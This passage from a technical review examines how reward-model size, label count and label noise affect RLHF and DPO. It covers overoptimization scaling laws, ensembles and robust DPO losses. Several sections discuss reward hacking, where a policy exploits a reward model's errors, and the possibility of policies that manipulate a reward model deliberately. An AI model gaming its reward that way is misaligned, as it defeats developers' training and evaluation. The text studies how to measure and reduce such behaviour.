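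They then optimized a 1.2B policy against each proxy using two methods, best-of-$n$ sampling and PPO (proximal policy optimization), the reinforcement learning algorithm used to train InstructGPT. For best-of-$n$, the KL divergence from the original policy is $\log n - (n-1)/n$, so picking the best of 1,000 responses gives a divergence of 5.9 nats (the unit for natural logarithms).

With $d = \sqrt{\text{KL}}$ as the distance moved, two formulas fitted the gold score $R$:

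$$R_{\text{bon}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

The coefficients $\alpha$ and $\beta$ have different values for the two methods. In both formulas $\alpha$ drives the early rise and $\beta$ the later fall. Setting the derivative to zero gives the peak. For best-of-$n$, $\alpha - 2\beta d = 0$, so the peak is at $d^* = \alpha/2\beta$ and its height is $\alpha^2/4\beta$. For reinforcement learning, $\alpha - \beta\log d - \beta = 0$, so the peak is at $d^* = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$ and its height is $\beta e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$. (Gao and colleagues label a plot of maximum best-of-$n$ scores with $\alpha/2\beta$, but this is the distance at which the maximum occurs.)

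As the proxies grew, the coefficients for best-of-$n$ changed smoothly, roughly with the logarithm of the number of parameters. For reinforcement learning, one value of $\alpha$ worked for every size and only $\beta$ fell. A modest fall in $\beta$ has a large effect. For example, with the invented values $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.5$, the gold score peaks at 1.36, at a KL divergence of 7.4 nats. If a larger proxy lowers $\beta$ to 0.4, the peak rises to 1.79 and occurs at 20 nats. A larger proxy therefore allows more optimization before the true reward falls. Gao and colleagues attribute $\beta$ mostly to the reward model's failures on responses outside its training distribution, which the signal-and-noise model omits.

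These results are useful for judging a 125M reward model, because 125 million is near the middle of the range from 3 million to 3 billion on a logarithmic scale. Its behaviour lies on a measured trend, at least for this kind of task and with this many labels. A forecast for a 70B reward model would extend the trend to 23 times the largest size measured. Gao and colleagues successfully predicted the effect of stronger optimization, choosing the best-of-$n$ formula from data up to $n = 1{,}000$ and then testing it up to $n = 60{,}000$. They didn't test whether small reward models predict larger ones in the same way.

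The trend also has a lower limit. The team trained two more proxies with fewer than 3 million parameters, but excluded them after finding that their accuracy was near chance and their results didn't fit the trend. This was reasonable, but the smooth curve therefore describes only reward models large enough to learn the task. On a harder task the limit could be well above 3 million parameters, and a researcher can't locate it from the curve alone.

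There was a similar threshold for the amount of data. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size had a validation loss close to $\log 2 = 0.693$, the loss from guessing. Training on the same comparisons again barely helped. Averaged over sizes, the loss was 0.686 after one pass through 2,000 comparisons, 0.684 after four passes through the same 2,000, and 0.655 after one pass through 8,000. Larger proxies didn't need substantially fewer comparisons to pass the threshold, although Gao and colleagues say this contradicts some of their other internal findings and may be an artefact of the setup. Above the threshold, larger proxies generally improved faster as the data grew.

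Gao and colleagues also suspected that two reward models with the same validation loss would be equally robust to optimization, regardless of their size and how much data they were trained on, and found weak evidence for this. If it is true, a small reward model trained on many labels can substitute for a larger one trained on fewer, and validation loss is a better basis for comparing experiments than parameter count.

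### Does the size of the policy matter as well?

The same team compared the 1.2B policy with a 6B policy, using a 12M proxy for both. The 6B policy started with a higher gold score and gained less from optimization. However, both policies' gold scores peaked at almost the same KL divergence, and the gap between proxy and gold scores was almost the same. Repeating the comparison with a 3B proxy gave similar results.

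This was unexpected, since a more capable policy might have found the proxy's errors more quickly. It is encouraging for small-model research because it suggests that researchers can use a small policy to learn how far it is safe to optimize against a given reward model. But the comparison covers only two policy sizes, one about five times the other, and even the smaller is about ten times the size of GPT-2 small. Gao and colleagues also doubt that their policies were capable enough to manipulate a reward model deliberately, and warn that their scaling laws may not hold for policies that are.

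With DPO, the reward model grows along with the policy. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) cites earlier work in which a 6.9B model overoptimized less than a 1B model under direct alignment, the family of methods that includes DPO. This is compatible with the results of Gao and colleagues if the improvement comes from the larger reward model. A 125M DPO experiment may therefore show more severe overoptimization than a large one, and a method that prevents overoptimization may look more valuable than it would at production scale.

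### The limit set by the number of labels

Gao and colleagues found that more labels raised the gold score, but they couldn't describe this relationship as cleanly as the effect of reward model size. In *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) derived a formula for the effect of the number of labels and tested it with a 70B gold reward model.

Their theory starts with a large stock of possible responses, whose true rewards are independent Gaussian draws with standard deviation $\sigma$. Each response is a suitable answer to a given prompt with probability $p$. A dataset compares $M$ pairs of responses, and a policy that has seen the results may move at most $K$ nats from a base policy that knows nothing about the rewards. The average gain in true reward is then at most

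$$\Delta \le \sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}$$

The minimum reflects two limits, one on how far the policy moves and one on how much information the data contain. A policy that stays within $K$ nats of the base policy can't raise an average Gaussian reward by more than $\sigma\sqrt{2K}$. As for information, $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ responses, of which about $2pM$ suit the prompt. The data contain no information about any other response, so its expected reward is the average. The policy therefore can't do better than pick the best suitable response in the data, and the expected maximum of $N$ Gaussian draws is at most $\sigma\sqrt{2\log N}$. Aouad and colleagues also construct a dataset and a proxy whose gain grows at the same rate, so the bound is tight up to a constant factor.

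The gain therefore grows slowly with the number of labels. If every response suits every prompt ($p = 1$), increasing $M$ from 600 to 300,000 raises the information limit from 3.8$\sigma$ to 5.2$\sigma$, a 37% increase for 500 times as many labels. The percentage is larger when $p$ is smaller. The formula also implies that $K$ should grow with $\log(pM)$. With few labels, moving the policy far from its starting point risks overoptimization and cannot produce a larger true gain.

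The bound doesn't depend on parameter count or on how the proxy is fitted, so under the theory's assumptions even an enormous reward model can't beat the limit set by its labels. But the independence assumption rules out the main advantage of a larger model, because it means that learning that one response is good provides no information about a similar response. A real reward model generalizes from one to the other using what it learned in pretraining, and a larger model probably does this better. The theory is therefore more useful for predicting how gains grow with the number of labels than how they grow with model size.

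To test how a reward model's size affects its quality, Aouad and colleagues sampled 600 responses from Qwen3-4B-Instruct to each of 1,000 prompts and made 300 pairs per prompt, or 300,000 in all. The gold model labelled the pairs. They then trained proxies of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, enlarging the dataset by adding prompts with all 300 of their pairs. Each proxy picked the best of $n$ responses to each of 128 new prompts, for $n$ up to 8,192, and they recorded the highest average gold reward it reached at any $n$.

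For the 0.6B proxy with noiseless labels, the predicted form, a curve in $\sqrt{\log M}$, explained 99.2% of the variation between ten training runs. Curves in $\sqrt{M}$ and $M$ explained 80.3% and 57.1%. The predicted form also fitted the 1.7B proxy (98.9%) and the 4B proxy (97.2%), and the fits were slightly looser in a separate set of runs with noisy labels. The predicted form worked almost equally well when the team replaced best-of-$n$ with an idealized form of reinforcement learning, which reweights the same sampled responses according to their proxy scores.

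A team that studied only the smallest proxy (0.6B) could not have chosen between $\sqrt{\log M}$ and plain $\log M$, which explained 99.0% of the variation. The two curves have nearly the same shape between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, but their forecasts differ more. If the dataset grew another hundredfold, to 30 million comparisons, $\log M$ predicts a further gain equal to 74% of the gain already observed, and $\sqrt{\log M}$ predicts 59%. For the 1.7B and 4B proxies, a statistical test favoured the square root.

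Both of the optimization methods that Aouad and colleagues used selected or reweighted responses that a fixed 4B model had already written. They didn't train a policy, which can drift towards responses that this model would almost never produce. The fits test the shape of the curve at each proxy size, not how much extra reward a larger proxy earns. The close fits are still notable because the true rewards weren't Gaussian. On the four prompts the team examined, the gold scores all had a longer tail of bad responses than of good ones.

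### What larger reward models learn

A smooth curve for overall reward can hide large differences between skills. In *WorldPM*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025) trained reward models of 1.5, 7 and 72 billion parameters on 15 million preference pairs from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites. They tested the models on three kinds of judgement.

On adversarial tests, in which the worse response is well written but contains a factual error or misses the question, models of all three sizes improved steadily with more data. On objective tests, where coding, mathematics or knowledge questions have a checkable answer, the results depended on size. The 1.5B model failed to generalize to any of the six test sets. The 7B model improved slightly on two but got worse on some of the harder ones. The 72B model improved on all six. This is another apparent threshold, and an all-or-nothing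 metric can't explain it, because Wang and colleagues measured the Bradley–Terry loss, which is graded. However, this loss heavily penalizes confident mistakes, so a rising loss doesn't necessarily mean the model ranked fewer pairs correctly.

On subjective tests, which used the opinions of people or GPT-4, more data brought no lasting improvement at any model size, and there was no notable difference between the 7B and 72B models. Wang and colleagues suspect that style is part of the reason. Early in training, their reward model was right on 82% of pairs when the preferred response was longer, but on only 57% when it was shorter. Accuracy on the pairs with a shorter preferred response rose slowly with more data. Larger models also relied less on length and formatting, which lowered their scores when the human or AI judges liked long, heavily formatted answers. With style controlled for,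 the 72B model did better than the 7B model on the human-labelled tests.

*Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) reports a similar pattern for reward models of 7, 14, 32 and 72 billion parameters. The larger ones performed better, and the smaller ones tended to judge a response's style instead of its overall quality. A 125M reward model probably has this weakness to a greater degree. If so, a small study may be testing how a method performs when the reward favors length, and its results could be misleading about how the method would perform with a large reward model that has subtler errors.

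Better data can outweigh a very large difference in size. In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) trained eight reward models on up to 40 million pairs. Most of the models were trained on a subset of 26 million pairs that people and language models had curated. The table gives accuracy for five of the eight and for INF-ORM, the best earlier open reward model in their comparison. The overall score is an average over seven benchmarks. The two style columns come from RM-Bench, where the more polished response is the better one in easy pairs and the worse one in hard pairs. The factuality column comes from RewardBench 2, where the reward model chooses one of four responses.

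| Reward model | Parameters | Overall | Style, easy | Style, hard | Factuality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork V2 (Qwen3) | 0.6 billion | 70.9 | 90.3 | 54.8 | 58.2 |
| Skywork V2 (Qwen3) | 1.7 billion | 75.2 | 93.0 | 59.7 | 65.8 |
| Skywork V2 (Qwen3) | 4 billion | 77.8 | 92.1 | 67.9 | 77.3 |
| Skywork V2 (Qwen3) | 8 billion | 79.3 | 91.9 | 70.1 | 79.8 |
| Skywork V2 (Llama 3.1) | 8 billion | 85.8 | 97.0 | 86.5 | 84.6 |
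| INF-ORM (Llama 3.1) | 70 billion | 73.8 | 92.1 | 54.0 | 74.1 |

As Qwen3 models get larger, accuracy barely changes on the easy style pairs but rises by 15 points on the hard ones. Factuality scores rise by nearly 22 points, perhaps because a reward model can detect a factual error only if it has learned the relevant fact. But the 70B model does no better on the hard style pairs than the 0.6B one, and its overall average is lower than the 1.7B model's. At 8 billion parameters, changing the base model from Qwen3 to Llama 3.1 adds 6.5 points, more than increasing the Qwen3 model from 1.7 to 8 billion parameters does.

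Liu and colleagues evaluated their own models, which is a reason for caution, but their results have some independent support. Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) obtained nearly identical scores for several of the Skywork models on their benchmark, *RewardBench 2*. They also trained their own reward models and found that larger ones generally scored higher. Mathematics was an exception, where 7B reward models built on Qwen 2.5 beat 70B ones built on Llama 3.1.

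A more accurate reward model doesn't always produce a better policy. Malik and colleagues had 113 reward models each choose among 16 responses from an 8B policy. The reward models' benchmark scores had a correlation of 0.87 with performance after this selection. They then used 17 reward models to train the same policy with PPO. Before training, the policy averaged 54.1 on nine tasks. With compatible reward models that scored anywhere from 49.8 to 68.5 on the benchmark, it ended at a similar level, close to the 60.3 of a comparable DPO model. The accuracy gained from a larger reward model may therefore help a great deal with one optimization method and hardly at all with another.

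### Ensembles of very small reward models

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, tested a method on reward models even smaller than 125 million parameters. They trained five copies of a reward model with different random seeds and combined the scores in one of three ways. The first was to take the average. Worst-case optimization took the lowest of the five scores, so that a response had to satisfy every copy. Uncertainty-weighted optimization took the average and subtracted a penalty proportional to the variance between the scores:

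$$R(x,y) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_i R_i(x,y) - \lambda \cdot \frac{1}{k}\sum_i \Big(R_i(x,y) - \frac{1}{k}\sum_j R_j(x,y)\Big)^2$$

Here $R_i$ is the score from copy $i$, $k$ is the number of copies and $\lambda$ sets the size of the penalty. The signal-and-noise model explains why combining scores can help. If the five copies made independent errors, averaging would divide the error variance by five. A real share of 0.50 would become 0.83, and pairwise accuracy would rise from 75% to 87%. But the copies use the same pretrained model and the same labels, so they make many of the same errors. If the correlation between their errors is 0.8, the real share rises only to 0.54 and the accuracy to 76%.

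Coste and colleagues used proxy reward models of 7M, 44M and 1.3B parameters, a 1.4B policy and a 7B gold reward model. With the 44M proxies and correct labels, ensembles improved the final gold score of best-of-$n$ sampling by about 30% over a single reward model. When a quarter of the labels were flipped, the improvement was about 75%. Worst-case and uncertainty-weighted optimization both eliminated overoptimization in best-of-$n$, but averaging didn't when the labels were noisy. With PPO, the two conservative methods also needed a small KL penalty to prevent overoptimization. A single reward model needed a penalty twenty times larger, which noticeably reduced performance.

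The team repeated the comparison at all three proxy sizes and found that ensembles still helped at 1.3 billion parameters, on top of the benefit from the larger reward model. This is considerably stronger evidence than a test at 44 million alone. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) tested another model family, OPT, with a 1.3B policy, 1.3B proxies and a 6.7B gold model, and also found that combining scores reduced overoptimization. One version used a single reward model with three output layers, which takes much less compute than three full copies.

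Neither study included proxies larger than 1.3 billion parameters, and the benefit of ensembles at larger sizes depends on whether the copies still make different errors. Jacob Eisenstein and colleagues reported in 2023 that ensembles reduce reward hacking but don't eliminate it, because all the copies can wrongly favor the same outputs. They found that copies with different pretraining runs worked better than copies that differed only in fine-tuning. Separate pretraining is practical for a 44M model but takes too much compute for a very large one, so the more effective kind of ensemble may be the harder one to use at production scale.

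### Pairing a small policy with a large reward model

If small reward models are the problem, a researcher might keep the 125M policy and use a much larger reward model. This is possible on modest hardware because the reward model only has to score responses, and a 7B model needs about 14 gigabytes of memory at two bytes per parameter. However, scoring would take more than ten times as much computation per token as training the policy.

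A larger reward model improves the results of a fixed policy. Gao and colleagues found this for their 1.2B policy as the proxy reward models grew to 3 billion parameters. Wang and colleagues generated 256 responses to each prompt with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and used their 7B and 72B reward models to choose among them. The 72B model's choices were significantly better on Arena Hard, a benchmark in which an AI judge compares responses. Pairing a small policy with a large reward model should also reduce the crude preference for length, and it keeps the reward model constant when researchers compare policies of different sizes.

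A reward model can only select from the responses the policy generates. Suppose that one in a million responses from a 125M policy contains a correct proof. With 1,000 samples, the chance that any of them is correct is about 0.1%, however accurate the reward model is. An accurate reward model may also give almost equal scores to uniformly poor responses. Malik and colleagues cite work by Noam Razin and colleagues showing that reinforcement learning is affected by how much a reward model's scores vary across a policy's responses, as well as by how accurate the scores are. When the scores vary little, the policy gets little guidance about how to change.

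A reward model may also be incompatible with the policy. In the PPO experiments by Malik and colleagues, performance fell sharply when the reward model came from a different lineage than the policy, even if its benchmark score was high. One such pairing combined a Tulu 3 policy with a reward model built on Llama 3.1 Instruct, although both descend from the same Llama 3.1 base model. Performance also dropped when the reward model was trained on different prompts from those used in PPO. All of these policies had 8 billion parameters, so the size of the drop at 125 million is unknown. The safest choice is probably to train a larger model from the policy's own family as the reward model, using the experiment's prompts. The OPT family is suitable because it includes much larger models. This precaution wouldn't help with DPO, where a large reward model can only label the preference pairs.

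The relative sizes of the policy and reward model also affect what an experiment can test. A 125M policy trained with a 7B reward model, 56 times its size, may show little overoptimization simply because the reward model has few errors that such a small policy can find. Coste and colleagues used a 1.4B policy with proxy reward models as small as 7M parameters, and overoptimization was easy to observe. Testing a defence against overoptimization requires a reward model with errors that the policy can exploit, but the large reward model is better for comparing methods for learning from good feedback.

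## Do noisy preference labels matter more or less as models grow?

Even very large reward models learn from preference labels, many of which are wrong. In *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?*, Im and Li (2025) cite an estimate of 25 to 30% label noise in HH-RLHF, the public preference dataset from Bai and colleagues. Whether such errors harm large models more than small ones depends on their cause. The most direct experiments compare models with at most 8 billion parameters.

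### Where wrong labels come from

Some wrong labels are random flips, such as misclicks, which are equally likely on easy and hard pairs. Others occur because the annotator is unsure which response is better, mostly on pairs of similar quality. The Bradley–Terry model describes this second kind of error, since its chance of a wrong label falls as the gap between the two rewards grows. In both cases annotators still choose the better response more than half the time, so the errors average out as the dataset grows.

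Collecting more labels doesn't remove disagreement among annotators. If 60% like short answers and 40% like long ones, more labels give a more precise estimate of the split, but no policy can satisfy everyone. Systematic bias is worse. If annotators tend to prefer a confident answer to a correct one, the model learns this preference more reliably from more labels.

*Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), an OpenAI paper about training strong models on labels from weaker ones, shows that random and systematic label errors affect training differently. The team trained simple classifiers on a language model's internal representations of science questions. When the wrong labels were random, the classifiers became substantially more accurate than their labels. When the labels came from a weaker classifier that used only some of the same features, a stronger classifier could reproduce the errors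 exactly and barely improved on the labels. The team then added random flips to the weaker classifier's labels. Training on these recovered roughly the weaker classifier's accuracy, so the random errors had averaged out while the systematic ones remained.

### The cost of random flips

At the start of DPO training the policy is identical to its reference, so every pair has the same weight in the gradient. Write $g$ for the contribution of one correctly labelled pair. A flipped label reverses it to $-g$. If a share $\varepsilon$ of the labels are flipped at random, the average contribution is

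$$(1-\varepsilon)\,\mathbb{E}[g] - \varepsilon\,\mathbb{E}[g] = (1-2\varepsilon)\,\mathbb{E}[g]$$

Label noise multiplies the useful signal by $1-2\varepsilon$. It hardly changes the scatter, because $g$ and $-g$ have the same length and single pairs usually differ far more from one another than their average differs from zero. Averaging over $n$ pairs divides the scatter by $\sqrt{n}$, so the signal-to-scatter ratio is proportional to $(1-2\varepsilon)\sqrt{n}$. A noisy dataset therefore needs $1/(1-2\varepsilon)^2$ times as many pairs to match a clean one.

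| Labels flipped at random | Signal that remains | Data needed to match clean labels |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 80% | 1.6 times |
| 20% | 60% | 2.8 times |
| 30% | 40% | 6.3 times |
| 40% | 20% | 25 times |

Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, derived the same factor more rigorously, for a loss that corrects for flips and a simplified policy that is linear in a fixed set of features. With $d$ parameters and $n$ pairs, the error in the learned parameters is at most proportional to

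$$\frac{1}{1-2\varepsilon}\sqrt{\frac{d}{n}}$$

The number of parameters affects how many clean pairs the policy needs, but not the factor by which flipped labels multiply that number. The formula gives an upper bound on the data needed, which rises with the size of the policy. This bound ignores what the model learned in pretraining, and a large pretrained model may well need fewer examples than a small one.

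If larger models need fewer clean pairs, noise would appear to matter less as models grow, even if it multiplies the number of pairs needed by the same factor at every size. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a 125M model needs 10,000 clean pairs to learn a behaviour and a much larger model needs 2,000. With 20% of labels flipped, they would need about 28,000 and 5,600. A noisy dataset of 20,000 pairs would then be too small for the 125M model but more than enough for the larger one. A method that corrects for noise would show a clear benefit in the small experiment and perhaps none in the large one.

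### Closer pairs have noisier labels

Under the Bradley–Terry model, the noise rate depends on the responses as well as the annotators. Annotators mislabel 12% of pairs with a reward gap of 2 and 38% of pairs with a gap of 0.5. If a better policy tends to write two good responses that are closer in quality, the labels will be noisier even with the same annotators.

This argument could fail on some tasks. When asked for a proof, a strong policy may write one correct response and one wrong one, while a 125M policy writes two that are equally worthless. Researchers could test the argument by having the same annotators label pairs from policies of several sizes, but no one seems to have published such a measurement.

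The errors on near-ties also do less damage. In *On the Role of Preference Variance in Preference Optimization*, Guo, Li and colleagues (2025) proved that the DPO gradient for a prompt is at most proportional to $V^{1/3}$, where $V$ is the variance of the model's preference probabilities across pairs of its own responses. The variance is low for "Are you an AI assistant?" because the responses are many versions of the same answer, so there is little to learn. It is high for a request for help with hacking, which can produce either compliance or refusal. On UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset, training on the 10% of prompts with the highest variance gave better results than training on all of them. The noisiest labels may therefore belong largely to pairs that a developer could discard.

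Aouad and colleagues repeated part of their study of dataset size with Bradley–Terry noise. They drew each label at random, with probabilities set by the gap in gold reward, and 33.6% of the 300,000 labels differed from the noiseless ones. The predicted curve, in which the peak gold reward grows with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons, still fitted well. For best-of-$n$ sampling, the share of variation it explained fell from 99.2% to 95.1% with the 0.6B proxy and from 98.9% to 96.3% with the 1.7B proxy. They didn't test the 4B proxy with noisy labels.

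A curve can fit perfectly even when noise lowers the reward everywhere, so the slightly smaller drop in fit at 1.7 billion parameters is not evidence that larger models tolerate noise better. Aouad and colleagues' theory allows for this, because noise lowers the gain they can guarantee without changing the upper bound on the gain. They suspect the fit is looser because noisy labels require more comparisons before the predicted pattern becomes clear.

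For a flip rate of 33.6%, the random-flip formula gives a data requirement about nine times as large, which is probably too high here. Suppose, for example, that two-thirds of the pairs have a reward gap of 0.2 and one-third have a gap of 2. Their flip rates are 45% and 12%, and the average is 34%. Suppose also that each pair contributes to learning the true reward in proportion to its gap, as it would at the start of training if the reward were a weighted sum of features. The wide pairs then provide five-sixths of the signal and lose only 24% of their share to flips. Overall, 65% of the signal survives, compared with 32% if the same number of flips fell at random. Matching clean labels would take about 2.4 times as much data, compared with nearly ten times for random flips.

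A small study that flips labels uniformly can therefore exaggerate how much Bradley–Terry noise matters, even for a model of the same size. *PORT* (2026) used HH-RLHF to compare uniform flips with flips that depended on the reward gap, both at a rate of 40%. Its token-weighting method beat the strongest alternative by about four points of win rate in both cases. This is useful evidence that the method works under more than one type of noise, but it doesn't address model size.

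### Losses that correct for flips

Eric Mitchell proposed conservative DPO (cDPO) in 2023 as a simple adjustment for noisy labels. Write $L(y_w, y_l)$ for the DPO loss on a pair as labelled and $L(y_l, y_w)$ for the loss with the label reversed. Conservative DPO mixes the two:

$$L_{\text{cDPO}} = (1-\varepsilon)\,L(y_w,y_l) + \varepsilon\,L(y_l,y_w)$$

For a single label, this loss is lowest when the policy's implied probability that the preferred response wins is $1-\varepsilon$. With $\varepsilon = 0.2$, training stops increasing the policy's confidence at 80%. This limits overconfidence, but it doesn't undo the effect of the wrong labels. Chowdhury and colleagues proposed robust DPO (rDPO), which subtracts the reversed loss instead of adding it:

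$$L_{\text{rDPO}} = \frac{(1-\varepsilon)\,L(y_w,y_l) - \varepsilon\,L(y_l,y_w)}{1-2\varepsilon}$$

Let $A$ be the loss under the true label and $B$ the loss under the wrong one. The numerator is $(1-\varepsilon)A - \varepsilon B$ when the label is right, which has probability $1-\varepsilon$, and $(1-\varepsilon)B - \varepsilon A$ when it is wrong, which has probability $\varepsilon$. The $B$ terms cancel in the average, leaving $(1-2\varepsilon)A$, and dividing by $1-2\varepsilon$ gives $A$. On average, robust DPO therefore has the same loss as ordinary DPO on clean labels.

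Suppose one response in each pair is always better and annotators mislabel 20% of pairs. With enough data, ordinary DPO learns an 80% probability that the better response wins. Conservative DPO learns 68%, because it discounts the labels and so moves the probability further toward 50% than the labeling errors already have. Robust DPO approaches 100%.

Robust DPO achieves this by changing how much each pair contributes to the gradient. If $p$ is the policy's probability that the labelled winner is better, ordinary DPO gives the pair a weight of $1-p$. As the policy becomes confident, correctly labelled pairs have weights near zero and flipped pairs have weights near one, so the flipped pairs account for a growing share of the gradient. Robust DPO adds $\varepsilon/(1-2\varepsilon)$ to every weight, which is one-third when $\varepsilon$ is 0.2. A flipped pair then has at most four times the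 weight of a correct one, and there are four times as many correct pairs, so the total weight of the flipped pairs never exceeds that of the correct ones.

This cancellation happens across different pairs, so it fails for a model that memorizes each pair separately. The weight of a flipped pair never reaches zero, so repeated training on it keeps increasing the model's confidence in the wrong answer. A model with more capacity to memorize might benefit less from the correction, or its training might need to stop earlier.

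Chowdhury and colleagues tested both losses on GPT-2 large (774 million parameters) and repeated one comparison with Llama-2-7B. In the first task, the policy continued IMDb film reviews, and a sentiment classifier supplied the true reward. They removed pairs with nearly equal rewards and flipped 40% of the remaining labels. The second task was dialogue on HH-RLHF, whose labels were already noisy, so they flipped none. The table gives the mean reward for the reviews and the percentage improvement in win rate over the SFT model for dialogue.

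| Loss | Reviews, GPT-2 large | Dialogue, GPT-2 large | Dialogue, Llama-2-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.88 | 22.2 | 45.8 |
| Conservative DPO | 0.83 | 18.3 | 39.2 |
| Robust DPO | 0.99 | 24.3 | 51.2 |

On the film reviews, robust DPO with noisy labels matched the 0.99 that ordinary DPO reached with clean ones, probably because the task is too easy to show the effect of noise. Robust DPO had already reached 0.99 after 200 steps of 16 pairs. By the random-flip formula, those 3,200 noisy pairs are equivalent to about 128 clean ones, which was evidently enough to learn to write positive reviews. On a harder task, the same flip rate could hurt performance a lot.

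On dialogue, the three losses ranked in the same order at both model sizes. The advantage of robust over ordinary DPO grew from 2.1 points to 5.4, but only from 10% to 12% in relative terms. The judge also changed, from Llama-2-13B-chat for the GPT-2 policies to GPT-4 for the Llama ones. The results therefore support the direction of the effect at 7 billion parameters but provide little evidence about how its magnitude changes with model size.

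The best setting for dialogue was $\varepsilon = 0.1$, well below HH-RLHF's estimated noise rate of 25 to 30%. This is plausible if many of the errors are on near-ties, because the Bradley–Terry model in DPO already allows for those errors and $\varepsilon$ has to cover only the additional random flips. Setting $\varepsilon$ to the whole noise rate would probably overcorrect.

Neither loss addresses systematic errors. *Learning Where It Matters* (2026) compared random label flips with flips that favoured shorter responses, using Pythia-2.8B, an open base model. Dr. DPO, a method designed for noisy labels, did worse than ordinary DPO once the length-based flips affected 20% or more of the pairs. The paper's own method, GAPO, degraded gradually. A method that passes a test with random flips at 125M can therefore fail for reasons unrelated to model size, such as systematic label errors.

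### How well the model separates the responses

Im and Li come closest to directly testing how the effect of label noise changes with model size. They trained models with DPO and two related losses on sets of statements that express, or don't express, a particular disposition, and increased the share of flipped labels from 0 to 50%. They used Llama-3.2-3B as the small model, and Llama-3.1-8B and its instruction-tuned version as the larger ones.

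Their theory concerns the geometry of the model's internal representations. If the examples that call for one answer form a tight cluster, far from those that call for the other, a modest number of wrong labels barely moves the boundary between them. Test accuracy then stays high until the flip rate approaches 50%. If the clusters overlap, accuracy declines almost in proportion to the flip rate.

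The table gives the distance between the centres of the two clusters before training. The two dispositions are a desire to remove safety precautions and a willingness to make acausal trades (deals between agents who can't communicate).

| Model | Removing safety precautions | Acausal trades |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 3.3 | 10.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 5.1 | 18.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 7.2 | 19.5 |

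Averaged over ten runs, the 3B model was the least robust to flipped labels on both dispositions, and the instruction-tuned model was the most robust. This favours the view that noise matters less for larger models, and greater separation may explain why. However, the comparison covers only two sizes, from different Llama releases, and distances in the internal spaces of different networks aren't strictly comparable. On the first disposition, instruction tuning increased the separation by about as much as the move from 3 to 8 billion parameters. Im and Li found that robustness improved only slightly beyond a certain separation, so a trend from small models could flatten well before production scale.

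How well responses separate also depends on the task. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) trained an 8B reward model on increasingly noisy labels. Its accuracy on safety questions stayed high until all the labels were random, while its accuracy on reasoning and difficult chat questions fell more. Tasks that suit a 125M model, such as film-review sentiment, are likely to have well-separated responses, which makes noise look less harmful. The small model's poor representations have the opposite effect, and nobody has measured which bias is larger.

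### Do larger models memorize wrong labels more readily?

Larger models can memorize more, which could make wrong labels more harmful. *Memorization Without Overfitting* (2022) found that larger language models memorized their training text faster, even at the same learning rate, and memorized more of it before their predictions on new text began to get worse. Both findings suggest that the danger increases with size, but the experiment used ordinary text rather than preference labels. A model that memorizes a sentence from its training data has learned something true about that data, and may still not learn a label that contradicts everything else it has learned.

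Work on classification suggests that pretraining helps models resist wrong labels. *Memorisation versus Generalisation in Pre-trained Language Models* (2021) fine-tuned BERT, a text model whose standard version has 110 million parameters, on data with wrong labels. BERT learned the general pattern first and began to memorize the errors only after a long stable period, whereas a pretrained image model began memorizing them at once. The paper attributes BERT's resistance mainly to pretraining. RoBERTa was more resistant than DeBERTa, although DeBERTa scores higher on standard benchmarks, so models with higher benchmark scores aren't always more resistant to wrong labels.

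In *NoiseBench* (2024), model size made no visible difference to how models memorized wrong labels while learning to find names in text. DistilRoBERTa, with about 80 million parameters, went through the same stages as XLM-RoBERTa-Large, which is roughly seven times larger. This is encouraging for research on 125M-parameter models, but both models label words rather than choose between responses, and both are tiny by current standards.

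*Weak-to-Strong Generalization* covers a far wider range, with models from the GPT-4 family that differ by many orders of magnitude in training compute. Each larger model (the student) learned from the labels of a smaller one (the supervisor). On ordinary language tasks, larger students copied fewer of the supervisor's errors than smaller students did, even though they had more capacity to imitate them. This favours the view that better pretraining protects a model from label errors.

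The results were much worse on the task most relevant here, predicting the human preferences used for ChatGPT's reward models. Students usually closed about 10% of the gap between their supervisor's accuracy and the accuracy they reached when trained on correct labels. When the student was much stronger than its supervisor, its accuracy often rose at first and then fell before it had seen the whole dataset once. It can't have been memorizing repeated examples, so it must have been learning the supervisor's pattern of errors. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) reaches a compatible conclusion from theory, that strong models shouldn't be trained on weak labels for too long.

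Students overfitted much faster when the team mislabelled the longest prompts than when the errors were a weak model's natural mistakes. The paper warns that human errors could also be easier for a large model to imitate than a small model's errors, since pretraining data consist largely of human writing. If so, the tendency of larger models to imitate errors less could reverse with human annotators.

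Experiments with wrong labels in a prompt suggest that noise matters more as models grow. *Ground-Truth Labels Matter* (2022) gave five models, from GPT-2 XL to GPT-3, examples with incorrect labels. Sensitivity to the errors generally increased with size, then levelled off after 6 billion parameters. *Why Larger Language Models Do In-context Learning Differently?* (2024) offers a theoretical explanation: larger models attend to more features, including unhelpful ones from noisy pretraining data. The theory predicts no difference in robustness between large and small models if the pretraining data has no noise. Since a prompt doesn't change the weights, neither result shows what fine-tuning on the same errors would do.

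No study settles the question for preference training at production scale. There is modest evidence that larger models tolerate random errors better, because they seem to be better at separating good responses from bad ones and to need fewer clean examples. There is no good reason to expect size to help with systematic errors, and the reward-modelling results are a reason to worry. An experiment that randomly flips labels for a 125M-parameter model is informative only about random errors.

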